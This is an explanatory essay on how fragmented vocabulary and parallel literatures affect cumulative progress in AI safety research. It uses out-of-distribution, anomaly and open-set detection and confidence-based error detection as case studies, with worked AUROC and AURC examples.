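# Novelty Claims, Fragmented Literatures and Cumulative Progress in AI Safety Research

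## What does it mean for safety knowledge to accumulate?

AI safety is research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Its topics include making models resistant to misleading inputs, explaining how models work inside, testing them for dangerous capabilities and proposing ways to govern them. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends this broad definition but finds no consensus on it in practice, since researchers often treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal to the field or outside it. AI safety researchers often use different names for the same problem, or one name for different problems, and they have reasons to present their work as new. Whether these habits slow the field depends on what counts as progress.

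Progress in safety research is *cumulative* when researchers find, use, test and improve on earlier work, so that the field's overall knowledge grows. A growing number of papers is a poor measure of this. The mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom *Accumulating evidence in ecology* quotes, compared a science to a house and a collection of facts to a heap of stones. Philosophers disagree about how well real science fits this picture. Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argues that scientific progress is the accumulation of knowledge, while others have challenged the cumulative view since the 1960s, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) recounts. Under the definition used here, work that overturns an earlier result can still contribute to cumulative progress, because it involves finding, using and testing that result.

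The suspected obstacle is *fragmentation*, the division of work on one problem among groups that seldom cite, compare with or collaborate with each other.

### Duplicated work and replication

Researchers sometimes deliberately repeat an earlier study to check its result, which is called a *replication*. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, use a stricter definition, under which a study is a replication only if any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim. Agreement must raise confidence in the claim, and disagreement must lower it. Many studies called replications don't meet the second requirement, because the researchers would attribute a failure to different conditions and continue to believe the original claim.

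In *duplicated work*, researchers repeat an earlier result without knowing of it or without acknowledging it. The experiment may be identical to a deliberate replication. Suppose two teams each find that a model's low confidence predicts its mistakes. If the second team cites the first, readers can see that the same claim has been tested twice. Otherwise the results look like two separate discoveries, and perhaps nobody will notice if the numbers disagree.

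Nosek and Errington describe how Otto Loewi used frog hearts to show that nerves send signals by releasing a chemical, and how he and others then failed to repeat the experiment. Much later, researchers found that the season was critical, because the hearts of winter frogs respond to the chemical far more visibly than those of summer frogs. They could learn this only because they had compared the failures with the original success.

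### One word for several problems, several words for one

Psychologists have named two ways vocabulary can hide such connections. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces both to early books on mental measurement. In the *jingle fallacy*, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, people assume different things are the same because they share a name. In the *jangle fallacy*, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, people assume one thing is two because it has two names. Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement", which educators measured with separate tests and discussed as separate traits.

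In AI research, "hallucination", a word for false or unsupported output from a language model, may be an example of the jingle fallacy. *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett et al., 2025) lists several behaviours that researchers have called hallucination, including nonsensical text, factual errors and content that is absent from the input. If a model summarises a news article and adds a true fact from elsewhere, it has hallucinated under a definition based on absence from the input, but not under one based on factual error. Two laboratories using different definitions could report very different hallucination rates for the same summaries, and both could be correct.

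The jangle fallacy can be seen in the names for the task of spotting inputs unlike those a system was built for. Some researchers call it "anomaly detection" and others "out-of-distribution detection", so someone who searches for one phrase can easily miss papers that use the other.

The psychologist Jack Block wrote in 1995 that jingle suggests agreement where there is none, while jangle produces needless redundancy, sometimes because researchers do not know the history of their subject (quoted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, 2020). *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) described the same false agreement in machine learning, where papers that seem to be in dialogue may, for example, use "interpretability" for different concepts.

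Not every extra term is wasteful, though. *Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists have worried more about jangle than about jingle because standard statistics detect redundancy fairly easily, and that they risk mistaking real conceptual differences for needless duplication. In AI, too, two names may mark a difference in assumptions that matters for some uses and not for others. A quick look at the definitions will not always settle this, and running both groups' methods on the same data is a better test.

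### From preprint to conference

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences. They usually post a *preprint*, a version of the paper made public before peer review, most often on the server arXiv. At about the same time, they submit the paper to a conference by a fixed deadline. Several reviewers score it, the authors reply to the criticisms, and a senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. Accepted papers go into the conference's proceedings. Researchers commonly revise rejected papers and submit them to the next conference.

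*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) came out as a preprint in December 2025 and in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, on 15 July 2026, so other researchers could read and cite it for seven months before the proceedings appeared. Reviewers are well placed to notice that somebody has already published a result, but by the time they say so, a preprint's claim to be first may have spread widely.

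### Four checks

Cumulative progress is too broad to measure directly. Four narrower questions are easier to answer:

1. Do researchers compare new methods with the best earlier ones?
2. Do shared terms let others combine the results?
3. Do reported gains survive re-testing?
4. Do authors find and cite the relevant earlier work?

A field can keep working on the same problems without building on its earlier findings. Saghi, Sabouri and Chattopadhyay (2026) classified 4,790 papers from three software engineering conferences in *Are We Just Applying LLMs?*. Among the AI papers from 2023 to 2026, when large language models (LLMs) became dominant, 92.6% addressed problems that the field had already studied between 2018 and 2022. (A model assigned these labels, mainly from titles and abstracts, and the human coders who checked some of its other labels did not check these.) But two papers on automatic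 program repair, for example, may have few methods, assumptions or earlier findings in common. Saghi and colleagues argue that to tell whether newer work builds on earlier work or rediscovers it, one has to read the full papers and see whether the newer ones compare against credible older methods, carry forward known limitations and test earlier conclusions.

Comparison comes first on the list because improving on a weak method is little evidence of progress. A *baseline* is the simple or established method that a new one has to beat. One respondent to a survey that Saghi and colleagues analysed complained that many papers on LLMs never compare them with solutions that don't use LLMs. Without that comparison, a technique can look like an advance even if it performs worse than a ten-year-old method.

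Shared terms matter most to people who write reviews. If they average hallucination rates across papers that define hallucination differently, the result has no clear meaning. Formal review methods offer little protection, at least in psychology, where Hanfstingl and colleagues conclude that current systematic reviews and meta-analyses (which statistically pool many studies) fail to uncover jingle and jangle fallacies.

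Re-testing in other sciences gives reason for worry. Nosek and Errington report that six projects re-tested 190 claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and 90 of them (47%) held up. Comparable figures for AI safety are scarce. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with keeping the goals and behaviour of capable systems compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This evidence is thin because Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to run. Counting the later papers that re-test each claim would be more informative.

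Citation is the easiest of the four to count and perhaps the easiest to misread. Olteanu and colleagues argue that when authors fail to place their work within the earlier literature, readers have reason to doubt that it made progress, and that whole communities can drift into using their own terminology and source texts. But a citation may be a courtesy, and an older paper cited in a list of twenty has most likely had less influence than one whose method the citing researchers ran.

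### Why a slowdown is hard to prove

A field could fail all four checks and still have moved quickly. We can't measure how much fragmentation slows a field, because we can't observe the same field over the same years without it. Progress in machine learning is also hard to judge because the models keep improving. Saghi and colleagues point out that a higher score on a task may come entirely from a stronger model, without researchers understanding the problem any better.

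Medicine provides an example of more direct evidence. *Meta-research evaluating redundancy and use of systematic reviews when planning new studies* (Lund, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1992 analysis in which Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled trials of a heart-attack treatment in the order they appeared. By 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients, the pooled data already showed that the treatment saved lives. Another 25 trials, run through 1988, enrolled 34,542 patients, more than nine in ten of the total. They made the estimate more precise but hardly changed it.

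Lau could make this calculation because the trials tested one treatment and all counted deaths. AI safety papers are rarely so comparable. They use different models, datasets and measures, and the vocabulary problem makes it harder even to decide which papers to pool. As a result, the more fragmented a literature is, the harder it is to measure the harm fragmentation has done.

Another option is to ask researchers. *From Papers to Progress* (2026) draws on a survey of 280 people in software engineering, who described difficulty building on prior work and incentives that reward novelty over consolidation. Because the respondents are experienced and productive, the paper infers that the barriers are structural. That may be right, but a survey of researchers' beliefs about their field cannot show how fast it would have moved under other incentives. The analysis by Saghi and colleagues uses answers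 from the same survey, so it does not add independent support.

Most of the evidence on AI safety is therefore indirect. It consists of citation patterns, re-runs of old methods on common data, comparisons of definitions and studies of how reviewers behave. Each can show the existence of a mechanism that would slow a field down, but that doesn't establish how long the delay is.

### Reading a detection result

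Much of the best evidence comes from work on detecting when a model is wrong, and it relies on a few basic tools. A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Take one that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. For a given photograph it computes a raw score for each class, say 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for horse. The *softmax* function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum:

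cat: 7.39 / 11.21 = 0.66  
dog: 2.72 / 11.21 = 0.24  
horse: 1.11 / 11.21 = 0.10

The classifier answers "cat", and the largest of the three values, 0.66, can serve as its *confidence score*, a number that should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. This does not mean the answer has a 66% chance of being right. Because the function is exponential, modest changes in the raw scores change the confidence considerably. A cat score of 4.0 instead of 2.0 would have raised it to 0.93.

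Suppose the classifier labels five photographs. Its three right answers have confidences of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.66, and its two wrong answers have 0.70 and 0.40. We can judge the confidence score by pairing each right answer with each wrong one, which gives six pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in every pair except 0.66 against 0.70, so the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is 5/6, or about 0.83. In general, AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

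AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ranked. If all five lay between 0.90 and 0.99 in the same order, the AUROC would still be 0.83, although the classifier's confidences would be far too high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found much the same pattern in real classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, their classifier was wrong about 5% of the time, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 0.80. That confidence could be misleading on its own, but right answers tended to score higher still, and the AUROC for telling right from wrong was 0.93. Accuracy would have been a poor measure of error detection, because a detector that labelled every answer right would have been correct about 95% of the time while catching no errors.

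The same score also separated familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, with an AUROC of 0.95 when Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed in photographs of scenes from another dataset. They proposed this maximum softmax probability as a baseline for both tasks and invited others to beat it. Their own more elaborate detector beat it on some tasks but not others. The baseline clearly left room for improvement. With a program that labels parts of speech, trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles, it could barely tell blog text from newspaper text, at an AUROC of 0.61.

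## Why does detecting unfamiliar inputs have five names?

Researchers had long studied Hendrycks and Gimpel's second task, telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, when the two proposed their baseline in 2016. Versions of the task have had five names, which came into use at different times and in different fields.

*Anomaly detection* and *outlier detection* come from statistics. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the subject to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that appears to "deviate markedly" from the rest of its sample. Researchers have since tried to specify how large that deviation must be. Outlier detection is now mostly a data-mining task, such as removing bad records from a dataset, while anomaly detection is common in industrial inspection, where manufacturers use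 cameras to find defective products.

*Novelty detection* dates from the 1990s at the latest. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) points to Bishop's 1994 research on statistical methods for it. *Open-set recognition* came from computer vision. According to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), Scheirer and colleagues coined the term in 2012 for the task of classifying known classes while spotting unknown ones. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is the newest name. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates it to 2017, when Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper appeared at a conference, although "out-of-distribution" was in the preprint's title a year earlier.

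Each field has its own customary tests, but the tests are often similar. In anomaly detection and the simplest kind of novelty detection, researchers train a system on one digit from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and test whether it rejects the other nine. They may also train a novelty detector on six digits and test whether it rejects the other four. Open-set recognition can use the same split, but the system must also name the six known digits correctly. For outlier detection, researchers mix a few other digits into a set of images of one digit. OOD detection researchers usually take the unfamiliar inputs from a separate dataset. They might train on CIFAR-10's photographs and test with pictures of house numbers.

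The measures overlap even more. All five fields use AUROC. Open-set and OOD researchers also check accuracy on the known classes. OOD researchers often report how many unfamiliar inputs a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

### Four distinctions

Yang and colleagues proposed "generalized OOD detection" as an umbrella term for all five tasks, and sorted them by four distinctions.

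One distinction is between a change in appearance and a change in meaning. Let *X* be the input, here a photograph, and *Y* its label. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs P(*X*) changes but the distribution of labels P(*Y*) does not. A blurred photograph of a dog looks different from the training photographs, but "dog" is still the right label. In a *semantic shift*, P(*Y*) changes because new classes appear. This also changes P(*X*), since photographs of foxes don't look quite like photographs of cats or dogs.

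The known data may also form one class or several, and the system may have to classify known inputs as well as reject unknown ones. Finally, most of these systems learn from a training set and then evaluate new inputs as they arrive, but an outlier detector has all the data from the start.

Suppose a classifier has learned to tell cats from dogs, and then receives a sharp photograph of a fox, a blurred photograph of a dog, and a frame of pure static from a faulty camera sensor. Under these definitions, the right response depends on the task:

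| Task | Fox | Blurred dog | Static | Must it tell cats from dogs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection (appearance) | Outside the task | Flag | Flag | No |
| Anomaly detection (meaning) | Flag | Accept | Flag | No |
| Novelty detection | Flag | Accept | Flag | No |
| Open-set recognition | Flag | Label "dog" | Flag | Yes |
| OOD detection | Flag | Usually label "dog" | Flag | Yes |
| Outlier detection | Flag if rare | Flag if rare | Flag if rare | No |

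The static is hard to classify because both its appearance and its meaning have changed. A milder fault, such as a dark band across a picture of a dog, would count only as a change in appearance. The OOD row includes "usually" because Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk uses. A system that reads medical scans should perhaps refuse any scan unlike those it was trained on, even if the right diagnosis is one it was trained to recognize.

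Some of these differences are real because they change what counts as a correct answer. A detector of changed appearance should flag the blurred dog, but a detector of new classes should not. A system that must also name the animals has to distinguish cats from dogs. Outlier detection also depends on how common something is. If a third of the photographs in a folder showed foxes, it would be odd to call them outliers.

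Other differences are only, or almost only, in name. Yang and colleagues treat novelty detection and meaning-based anomaly detection as the same task. The two differ mostly in attitude, since users of novelty detection want to keep the unfamiliar input and learn from it, whereas anomaly detection tends to treat it as an error or a fraud. Open-set recognition and mainstream OOD detection also pose the same problem with different test sets. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), who run the shared benchmark OpenOOD, likewise describe them as two formulations of one problem. Their rules also differ, in that open-set researchers discourage the use of extra data in training, while OOD researchers often allow it.

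The umbrella term hasn't settled what the other names mean, and the surveys that set out to unify the fields disagree with each other. Salehi and colleagues say that anomaly detectors learn from data that may already contain some anomalies, while novelty detectors learn from clean data with a single known class. Yang and colleagues say that novelty detection can involve many known classes, and that learning from contaminated data is what distinguishes outlier detection. Both surveys came out in 2021, and Yixuan Li co-wrote both.

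Even "semantic shift" has more than one definition. In their formal set-up, Wang and colleagues say that it occurs when the relation between inputs and labels changes while P(*X*) stays the same. By that formula a run of fox photographs would not be a semantic shift, since it changes P(*X*), although new categories are exactly what their experiments test. (They give a more suitable definition later in the paper.)

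### The same idea in several fields

According to Salehi and colleagues, researchers studied anomaly, open-set and OOD detection independently, and ideas did not cross between them. Their main example is training a model on unrelated images, as examples of unfamiliar inputs, alongside the ordinary training data. This method is called *Outlier Exposure* in OOD detection, and another group called it "background modeling". One form of anomaly detection is also very similar, yet each version counted as new in its own field.

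Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote this survey, is also the first author of *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, so the complaint comes from within the field. The paper's title contains two of the rival names, and both surveys list it under a third.

Similar ideas don't prove that anyone duplicated work, though. The survey also lists methods that train a network on geometrically transformed images, such as rotated ones. They appear under novelty detection in 2018, OOD detection in 2019 and open-set recognition in 2020. The later teams may well have known about the earlier work, in which case the idea was spreading, if slowly. Distinguishing borrowing from rediscovery would require checking what each team read and cited.

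Different testing habits make it harder for fields to use each other's methods, even when researchers read each other's papers. Some detectors estimate how probable an input is under the training data, but they can assign higher probabilities to abnormal inputs than to normal ones. OOD researchers have proposed several remedies. Salehi and colleagues think the other fields could use them, but warn that they need further evaluation there because OOD researchers test so differently.

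### Both fields' methods on the same data

Wang and colleagues did this kind of evaluation for open-set recognition and OOD detection. They trained ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, in three ways: the standard way, with a method from open-set recognition, and with Outlier Exposure. They then applied about a dozen *scoring rules* to each trained network. A scoring rule turns the network's output into a single number for how familiar an input is. For OOD detection, they trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and showed them images from six other datasets. For open-set recognition, they trained the networks on some classes and showed them others, in four separate tests. All results are averages over five runs.

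They conclude that there is a "strong correlation" between how well methods do in the two settings. For the eleven scoring rules on networks trained the standard way, their published averages give a correlation coefficient of about 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Two weak methods account for much of this. Removing the worst, which scored below chance in open-set recognition, lowers the coefficient to 0.83, and removing the next worst as well lowers it to about 0.52. So a method that fails badly in one field will probably fail in the other, but the order of the good methods carries over less well. GODIN, the best rule in OOD detection, had an average AUROC of 0.972 there but 0.862 in open-set recognition, where it came sixth.

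The two rules that did well most consistently came from different fields but are almost the same. The *maximum logit score*, from open-set recognition, is the largest of the classifier's raw scores. The *energy score*, from OOD detection, is the logarithm of the sum that softmax divides by, apart from its sign. For the cat photograph in the previous section, the maximum is 2.0 and the logarithm is 2.42. The gap between them is at most the logarithm of the number of classes, and it is close to zero when one class's score is far above the rest. The two rules' average AUROCs were correspondingly close, at 0.944 and 0.945 in OOD detection and 0.903 for both in open-set recognition.

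Outlier Exposure performed best on these small benchmarks. It trains a network to spread its confidence evenly over the known classes when given any of the auxiliary images. With the 2016 baseline as the scoring rule, it raised the average AUROC from 0.934 to 0.986 in OOD detection and from 0.889 to 0.932 in open-set recognition.

Then Wang and colleagues moved to a larger network and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and the advantage disappeared. On corrupted photographs and artistic renditions of known classes, standard training reached an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.71 or 0.73 for Outlier Exposure, depending on the auxiliary images. On new categories, standard training averaged 0.84 and the better version of Outlier Exposure averaged 0.81. The other version, which used a collection of 15 million images, did worse than standard training on all of these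 tests.

Their explanation is that the 300,000 auxiliary images in the small experiments happened to resemble the test images, so the detector had already trained on images similar to the "unknown" inputs. The less the auxiliary images resembled the test images, the worse the detector did. Swapping in different auxiliary images on the small benchmarks also hurt performance, with the open-set result falling from 0.932 to 0.875, slightly below standard training. This makes the open-set researchers' dislike of extra training data look less like a needless restriction, because it would have kept this particular advantage out of their results.

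The comparison also tested an earlier finding. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), by Vaze, Han and others, reported a correlation of 0.97 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its skill at OOD detection, based on only four networks. Wang and colleagues found a counterexample when they trained one kind of network with two recipes. The less accurate version (91% against 93%) was better at OOD detection, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.90. They suggest that the relationship known from open-set recognition may not hold for OOD detection, which neither field could have learned from its own tests alone.

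### What the detectors measure

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes the more basic objection that most popular detectors don't test whether an input came from a different source than the training data. These detectors start from a classifier trained only on the known classes. Some check whether the classifier is uncertain about which label to give. Others check whether the input's *features*, the network's internal description of it, lie far from those of the training data.

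The cat-and-dog classifier only had to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. If a photograph of an airplane happens to share a feature the classifier uses to identify dogs, it may label the airplane a dog with high confidence, even though an airplane looks nothing like either animal.

Li and colleagues showed this in practice by training a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then gave it photographs of dogs. Training had never required the network to separate dogs from cats, so its features for the two almost completely overlapped, and a standard distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

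A classifier's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is unfamiliar, because the classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which one to name even though the photograph is familiar. When Li and colleagues tested how well uncertainty separates such photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Detectors based on the classifier's output, when set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 models.

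Another approach is to model the familiar data directly and flag whatever is improbable. Li and colleagues argue that asking whether an input is improbable is also different from asking whether it is unfamiliar, and they give a simple example. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns −2 and +2 the same low probability, although +2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar, and its AUROC as a detector is about 0.86. A model that wrongly places the centre of the familiar data extremely far to the left describes those data very badly. But it ranks values by how far right they lie, which is the best possible ranking here, and its AUROC is 0.92.

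Detection improves only slowly as models get bigger. To estimate the best that any feature-based method could do, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar examples, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar ones. Even with the features of a very large model, pretrained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC on a hard test was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Outlier Exposure improved the detection of new classes in most of their tests, but it cut accuracy by over 10% on images where only the appearance had changed, which makes it worse for a user who wants the blurred dog labelled "dog".

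The argument is convincing about what these detectors measure, but it is a weaker objection to using them. Uncertainty and distance are imperfect stand-ins for unfamiliarity, but they work well on many benchmarks, as the AUROCs above 0.9 in Wang and colleagues' experiments show. The alternative, estimating the probability that an input is unfamiliar, is also difficult because it requires some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like. Li and colleagues accept that in settings such as autonomous driving, these inputs may be different every time.

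### Would one vocabulary have helped?

With a common vocabulary, researchers might have found the fault somewhat sooner. Open-set researchers had long withheld some of a dataset's classes and tested on those, as the dog experiment does. These tests tend to be harder than the usual OOD tests, as the 2016 baseline's averages of 0.889 and 0.934 suggest. Anyone who saw the two fields as one would have had good reason to try the harder tests early.

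But open-set researchers already had those tests, and many of them still built detectors from classifiers. Yang and colleagues supplied a shared vocabulary in 2021, four years before Li and colleagues published their critique. The critique describes a different confusion, in which OOD researchers used one term for an uncertain label, unusual features and a different source. That is a jingle fallacy within a single field, and merging the five names would not have fixed it. Harder shared tests would probably have helped more than shared names.

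Some of the names have been merging without any formal decision. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, counted papers at leading venues up to June 2024 that applied models trained on both images and text to these tasks. They found thirteen on OOD detection and none on open-set recognition, whose tests OOD researchers had adopted. New names also keep appearing. Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan propose "Open World Detection" as an umbrella term for an even wider group of tasks.

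The name that remained after the merger, "out-of-distribution", has also changed its meaning. A model such as CLIP was trained on a vast collection of captioned images, which almost certainly included many foxes. Miyai and colleagues explain that this newer work therefore calls an input out-of-distribution if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed. A picture of a fox is out-of-distribution if the user lists only "cat" and "dog", but not once the user adds "fox", even though the model and its training data haven't changed.

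## What happened when separate error-detection methods were compared?

A classifier can also be wrong about familiar inputs, for instance by labelling an ordinary photograph of a dog "cat". Hendrycks and Gimpel meant their softmax baseline for these errors as well as for unfamiliar inputs, but later researchers mostly worked on one problem or the other. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found four largely separate fields producing confidence scores for classifiers:

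- *Misclassification detection* tries to tell a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, and usually measures success by AUROC.
- *Selective classification* lets a classifier decline to answer. Researchers typically fix a threshold, then report the error rate on the answers kept and the share of inputs answered, called *coverage*.
- *Predictive uncertainty* research attaches a degree of uncertainty to each prediction (what that means is disputed) and grades all the class probabilities together.
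- *OOD detection* flags inputs unlike the training data.

Researchers in all four fields say their work is needed for much the same reason: classifiers fail without warning, which is dangerous in medicine or driving. If they all want to catch a classifier's mistakes, their scores serve the same purpose and should be compared with one another. But each field had its own tests, and Jaeger and colleagues identified three faults in them.

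### Three faults in the tests

The measures did not allow a fair comparison. AUROC works well when every score is judged on the same mistakes, but some methods change how the classifier is trained, so it makes different mistakes. A method can therefore raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to spot. The measures used in uncertainty research mix the ranking of answers with *calibration*, which is whether answers given 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. They also need class probabilities, so they cannot evaluate methods that produce other kinds of scores.

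The tests also covered too few kinds of failure. Three of the fields tested almost entirely on data like the training data, while OOD researchers tested almost entirely on new classes. The tests therefore missed most cases in between, such as a blurred photograph, a scan from another hospital or a dog of an unfamiliar breed. Researchers who wanted to make classifiers more accurate had already built many test sets of such cases, but hardly anyone had used them to test confidence scores.

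The last fault applies only to OOD detection. Its tests measure whether a detector identifies unfamiliar inputs, even when the stated purpose is to catch errors. If a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a dog "cat", the detector scores better for accepting that answer, because the photograph is familiar. If the test counts blurred images as unfamiliar, the detector also scores better for rejecting a blurred photograph of a dog that the classifier labelled correctly. Jaeger and colleagues accept that testing for unfamiliarity makes sense in some anomaly detection, where there is no classifier whose mistakes could be caught.

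### A measure from selective classification

They recommended that all four fields use *AURC*, the area under the risk-coverage curve. Answers are ranked by confidence, and the error rate is calculated for the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on, until every answer is included. AURC is the average of these error rates, so lower is better.

Suppose two classifiers each label ten photographs. Classifier A makes one error, which has the third-lowest confidence. Classifier B makes three errors, which have the lowest, second-lowest and fifth-lowest confidence.

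| Answers kept | Error rate, A | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 1/8 = 0.125 |
| 9 | 1/9 = 0.111 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 1/10 = 0.100 | 3/10 = 0.300 |
| Average of all ten (AURC) | 0.034 | 0.096 |

A's error outranks two of its nine right answers, which gives an AUROC of 7/9, or 0.78. B has 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer and ranks 19 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.90. So B has the higher AUROC, although it lets through at least as many errors as A however many answers we keep. A is better on AURC, which depends on both how many errors the classifier makes and how well the confidence score ranks them.

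Both the task and the measure already existed. The idea of letting a classifier decline goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that read printed characters, and researchers in selective classification had already defined AURC. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that their work "does not propose a novel method, metric, or data set". Researchers in the other three fields could have borrowed the task definition years earlier. Borrowing the measure would have been harder, because its inventors treated AURC as a step towards *excess AURC*, which subtracts the best AURC possible for a classifier of that accuracy. This subtraction removes most of the penalty for making more errors, and that penalty is what separates A from B.

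### The comparison

Jaeger and colleagues then built a benchmark, FD-Shifts, and tested thirteen confidence scores on six image datasets. CIFAR-10, the similar but harder CIFAR-100, and a set of house-number photographs were standard research sets. The others were a subset of ImageNet, pictures from wildlife cameras, and microscope images of tissue that may contain cancer. The tests included ordinary images, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, images from new places or of new subtypes of a known class, and images of entirely new classes. They trained most of the classifiers five times and averaged the results.

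Three of the methods were closely related, as each trains a network to give an extra output that serves as its confidence. But ConfidNet came from misclassification detection, Deep Gamblers from selective classification, and a method by DeVries and Taylor from OOD detection. All three had appeared by 2019, but according to Jaeger and colleagues, nobody had compared them.

The table shows some of the results for convolutional networks, an older type of image classifier. The figures are AURC multiplied by 1,000. "Softmax with dropout" means running the network fifty times with random parts switched off and averaging the softmax outputs.

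| Confidence score | Wildlife | Wildlife, new cameras | Tissue | Tissue, new hospital | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.3 | 69.5 | 10.1 | 143 | 70.2 | 93.0 |
| Softmax with dropout | 52.6 | 65.9 | 6.9 | 151 | 67.0 | 81.4 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 5.0 | 132 | 72.7 | 88.8 |
| Deep Gamblers | 101 | 88.8 | 4.1 | 218 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 95.8 | 100 | 33.8 | 282 | 91.3 | 97.5 |

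None of the three methods beat the softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, though they did beat it on some tests. ConfidNet beat both versions of softmax on the tissue images, even at a new hospital, but its AURC on the wildlife pictures was more than twice that of plain softmax. A researcher who tested only on tissue images would have reported ConfidNet as a clear advance.

ConfidNet also provides a real example of classifiers A and B. The paper that introduced it reported a higher AUROC than softmax with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Jaeger and colleagues replicated this result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and softmax with dropout had a lower (better) AURC, narrowly on CIFAR-10 (5.23 against 5.32) and more clearly on CIFAR-100. ConfidNet's higher AUROC therefore didn't show that it would leave fewer undetected errors.

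Methods from OOD detection did best on new classes that looked nothing like the old ones. Jaeger and colleagues say this advantage vanished when the new classes resembled the old, but their figures show a small advantage in at least one such case. They tested a distance-based method, the *Mahalanobis distance*, on a vision transformer, a newer type of network, trained on CIFAR-100. When the new classes came from CIFAR-10, the method scored 219 and softmax scored 238, where lower is better. On new subtypes of known classes in the ImageNet subset, it did much worse than softmax, at 159 against 105.

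They also found that a rounding error had been weakening the softmax baseline. When a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds its softmax value to exactly 1, so many answers tie and can't be ranked by confidence. Switching from the usual 32-bit numbers to 64-bit numbers raised the transformer's AUROC for detecting errors on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95. The effect was slight for convolutional networks, but earlier papers that beat softmax on a transformer may have beaten a version weakened by rounding.

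Jaeger and colleagues re-implemented the rival methods, which always risks understating their performance, although they checked their versions against the published results. They left out one further method because they could not reproduce its results even with the original code. Their convolutional networks were small, and they tested only a few purpose-built methods, so their claim that no prevalent method beats softmax was broader than their tests supported.

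### Why better OOD detection can mean worse error detection

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why methods that do well in one field can fail in another. A classifier produces right answers, wrong answers about known classes, and answers about unfamiliar inputs, which are bound to be wrong. An error detector should reject both kinds of wrong answer, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should reject only the unfamiliar inputs. An OOD detector's results can therefore improve when it gives higher scores to wrong answers about known classes.

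They found this with the energy score, one of the two most consistent rules in the comparison of open-set and OOD methods described earlier. They trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes and used photographs of plants and animals from another collection as unfamiliar inputs. The energy score was better than softmax at OOD detection but hardly better at telling unfamiliar inputs from right answers. Its advantage came from scoring wrong answers about known classes more like right ones, which improved OOD detection but made the score less useful to someone who wants to avoid mistakes.

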